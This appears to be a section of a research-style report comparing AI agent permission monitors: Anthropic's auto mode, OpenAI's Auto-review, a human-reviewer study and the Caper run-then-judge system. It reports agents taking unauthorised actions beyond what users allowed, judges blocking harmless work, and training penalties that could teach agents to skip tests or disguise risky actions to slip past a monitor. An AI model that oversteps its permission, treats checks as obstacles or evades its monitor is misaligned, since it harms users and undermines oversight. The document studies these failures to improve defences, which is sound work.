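Anthropic measured mistaken blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

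The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on 9 misses in 52, so the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Such actions are probably subtler than the ones employees caught, so the judge may well miss a larger share of them.

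In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking for a tidier pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code) and hasn't authorised a force-push, which can overwrite the repository's history. In other cases, the judge treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one.

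Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is difficult because users don't spell out the limits of a short request. The judge will block steps they took for granted if it reads every request narrowly, and allow almost anything if it reads them generously.

### If one action in a thousand is dangerous

Anthropic has not published a base rate for dangerous actions, so assume that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 are then dangerous and 9,990 harmless:

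| | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Dangerous actions missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 8.3 | 40 | 1.7 | 17% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about five in six blocks are mistaken. The share of correct blocks would be 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the judge prevents. Anthropic cites the software company Gusto as evidence that auto mode is effective, because about 10% of sessions there contained a refusal. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, mistaken blocks alone would produce that share if sessions averaged about 26 reviewed actions.

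Forty mistaken blocks in 10,000 actions are tolerable because each normally leads to just one retry. The agent keeps its work, reads why the judge objected and usually finds another way. Under the cost-weighted rule for interrupting an agent, blocking can be worthwhile even when only 17% of blocks are correct. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* interrupted some agents more than twice per question, while auto mode's judge wrongly interrupts about once in 250 harmless actions. If its mistakes are independent, it takes about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate the 20 refusals that end a session.

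The judge may make mistakes more often outside Anthropic. By default, it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the repositories linked to that project. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the judge will block routine operations, such as writing to a team's cloud storage, until someone adds the company's systems to its trusted list.

The same verdicts would make a poor training penalty. Suppose a developer subtracts λ from the reward of every run that contains at least one flag. If the judge's errors are independent, the penalty distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones less and less as runs get longer:

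| Actions in the run | Harmless runs flagged | Runs with one dangerous action flagged | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 83% | 0.83λ |
| 50 | 18% | 86% | 0.68λ |
| 200 | 55% | 92% | 0.37λ |

Subtracting λ for each flag instead of once per run wouldn't solve the problem. A harmless run of 200 actions would lose 0.8λ on average, nearly as much as the 0.83λ for one dangerous action. The agent could avoid most of that loss by skipping commands, including the tests that show whether its code works.

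The judge's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If it regularly blocked uploads to a company's own storage, penalising blocked actions would teach the agent to avoid that storage altogether. Training could also lead the agent to replace other overeager actions with ones that resemble something the user has approved, because the judge tends to miss these.

### Auto-review and the sandbox boundary

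Codex relies more on fixed limits. By default, it works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. It must request permission to do anything outside these limits. Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user and does not widen the sandbox.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

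| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with three under Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review uses a separate agent because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which inclines it to treat a permission request as another obstacle.

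OpenAI's judge also reads more than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the judge typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make its own read-only checks, though it seldom does. It can therefore check whether a job number came from a list of the user's jobs, which Anthropic's judge can't, but the agent's own account of what it is doing could also mislead it.

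After a refusal, Codex receives the judge's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by indirect means. It may continue only if it finds a substantially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. A user who disagrees with the refusal can approve the exact action for one retry. The judge receives that approval when it reviews the retry, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

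| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Visible updates included |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| Agent stops after | 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
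| Recall on overeager actions | 83% of 52 real ones | 90.3% of synthetic ones |
| Refusals of acceptable actions | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The recall figures don't show that Auto-review is the better judge, because OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases, which can be easier than real ones. It used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Anthropic's judge missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

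The refusal rates also measure different things. In OpenAI's March 2026 sample, Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. At that rate, users would have allowed about six of the seven actions refused in the snapshot. Those refusals were not necessarily all mistakes, since users allow nearly everything, but it is unclear how many of the seven prevented any harm.

The sandbox boundary determines which actions Auto-review checks. If the boundary is too tight, the judge has to review many routine requests, and OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox before they teach the judge to approve these requests. An agent can still damage files it is allowed to edit without asking. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that a model that hides its intentions could act inside the sandbox without review.

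### Comparison with human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. Approving the request did no harm, because the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Four of the counts below (137, 110, 910 and 116) follow from the published ones by subtraction:

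| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's stayed the same. Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone.

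The paid testers had none of their own work at risk, so a programmer looking after a live database would probably be more careful. But an approval rate of 97% suggests that ordinary users aren't very careful either. More seriously, the study's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of auto mode's misses in March depended on whether the user had given permission. The study also didn't measure mistaken blocks, so a judge that refused every command would have scored 100%.

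Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. It included only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and on a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 or above counted as serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

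Unless the safety software flags harmless sessions equally often in both modes, these percentages don't show that auto mode reduces harm. Suppose that 6 in 10,000 sessions are seriously harmful in either mode and that the software flags all of them. If it flags 95 sessions per 10,000 under manual approval and 250 under auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, matching the published figures even though both modes are equally safe. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the flagging rates. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or given their agents different work.

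Anthropic designed both comparisons and used them to justify a change to its own product. The gap in the tester study is probably too large for that conflict of interest to explain all of it, but the session data are much weaker evidence. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Requests with unclear limits

An independent test in April produced a very different miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, or the extent of the permission, often was not. There were four kinds of task: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, deleting old branches, restarting services and deleting stored files. Ji and colleagues varied each task in three ways:

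- The wording had four levels, from a direct order to cancel a named job to a remark that an old job "could use attention".
- The number of items that the request might cover also had four levels, from one named target to a broad range that included other people's items.
- The environment was either low-risk, such as a development queue, or high-risk, such as a production queue.

This gave 32 requests per task and 128 in total. For each request, a fixed rule based on the owner, ticket number and environment determined which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran once on each request in an isolated container with mock tools. A Claude Opus model compared every action with the list of permitted targets, and a human annotator agreed with the model on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

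The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode let 115 of these through, or 81.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The breakdown by task also includes mistaken blocks:

| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
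| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Overall, auto mode blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at the same rate, so using its verdicts as a training penalty would have had no useful effect. It did distinguish authorised from unauthorised job cancellations, and repeated attempts at the same blocked command inflated the count of mistaken blocks on service restarts. In high-risk environments, the share of unauthorised actions it blocked rose from 12% to 25%, but the share of authorised actions it blocked rose more, from 9% to 35%.

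Auto mode slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed without touching a forbidden item, from 29.7% with all permission checks off to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the samples differ. Anthropic collected actions from ordinary work that had seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, such as a user's job and a colleague's with almost the same name, and more than half of the attempted actions were unauthorised. A judge that can't see tool results often can't tell whose job is whose. The April test also covered only one agent model on synthetic tasks, and Anthropic has changed the judge since.

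Still, both results suggest that auto mode has trouble judging how far the user's permission extends. Its recall in everyday use therefore depends on what share of dangerous actions are ambiguous. Neither study measured that share, but if half were as clear as those in the tester study and half as ambiguous as those in Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode would catch about 54% of them.

### Running the command before judging it

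A judge can also make a mistake because it doesn't know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. In one, the command deletes only the build files, but in the other, the project's settings make it also delete the source code and its history. A judge that reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete the source code.

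Their system, Caper, runs the command first and judges it afterwards:

1. The software saves a copy of the agent's container and runs the command there with network access switched off. It withholds the output from the agent.
2. It records what the command did and condenses the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any secrets that the command read. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.
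3. A judge compares these effects with what the user asked for.
4. If it approves, the agent gets the output and the changes remain. If it refuses, the software restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on SABER, a set of 682 programming tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly causes harm. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Setup | Harmful outcome | Completed without harm |
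|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Code with Caper | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Caper in the benchmark's own software | 6.7% | 48.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Claude Code rows, which use the same agent and judge model. That judge model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode result reflects Anthropic's rules and procedure but not Anthropic's own judge. Some tasks also contained planted instructions, which makes them unlike ordinary work.

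A further experiment used 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but in one of them the command ran a tool that destroyed a file. The same judge model received different evidence:

| Evidence besides the conversation | Harmful outcome | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
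| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects helped the judge catch more harm, but it still blocked harmless commands just as often. Observing the effects removed nearly all of these mistaken blocks, and the judge still blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. A weaker judge benefited less. Observed effects cut its mistaken blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

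Anthropic has moved a little in this direction by giving auto mode's judge evidence about an action's likely consequences that doesn't come from the agent's own account. The judge now receives the state of the repository when a command could discard unsaved changes, and it is given the destination's visibility, public or private, when the agent tries to upload to a repository.

A trial run of a command is practical only when its effects stay inside the container. With the network off, a trial run of the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have shown only that the agent was trying to contact a website. The judge would still have had to decide whether sending the form was part of the task.
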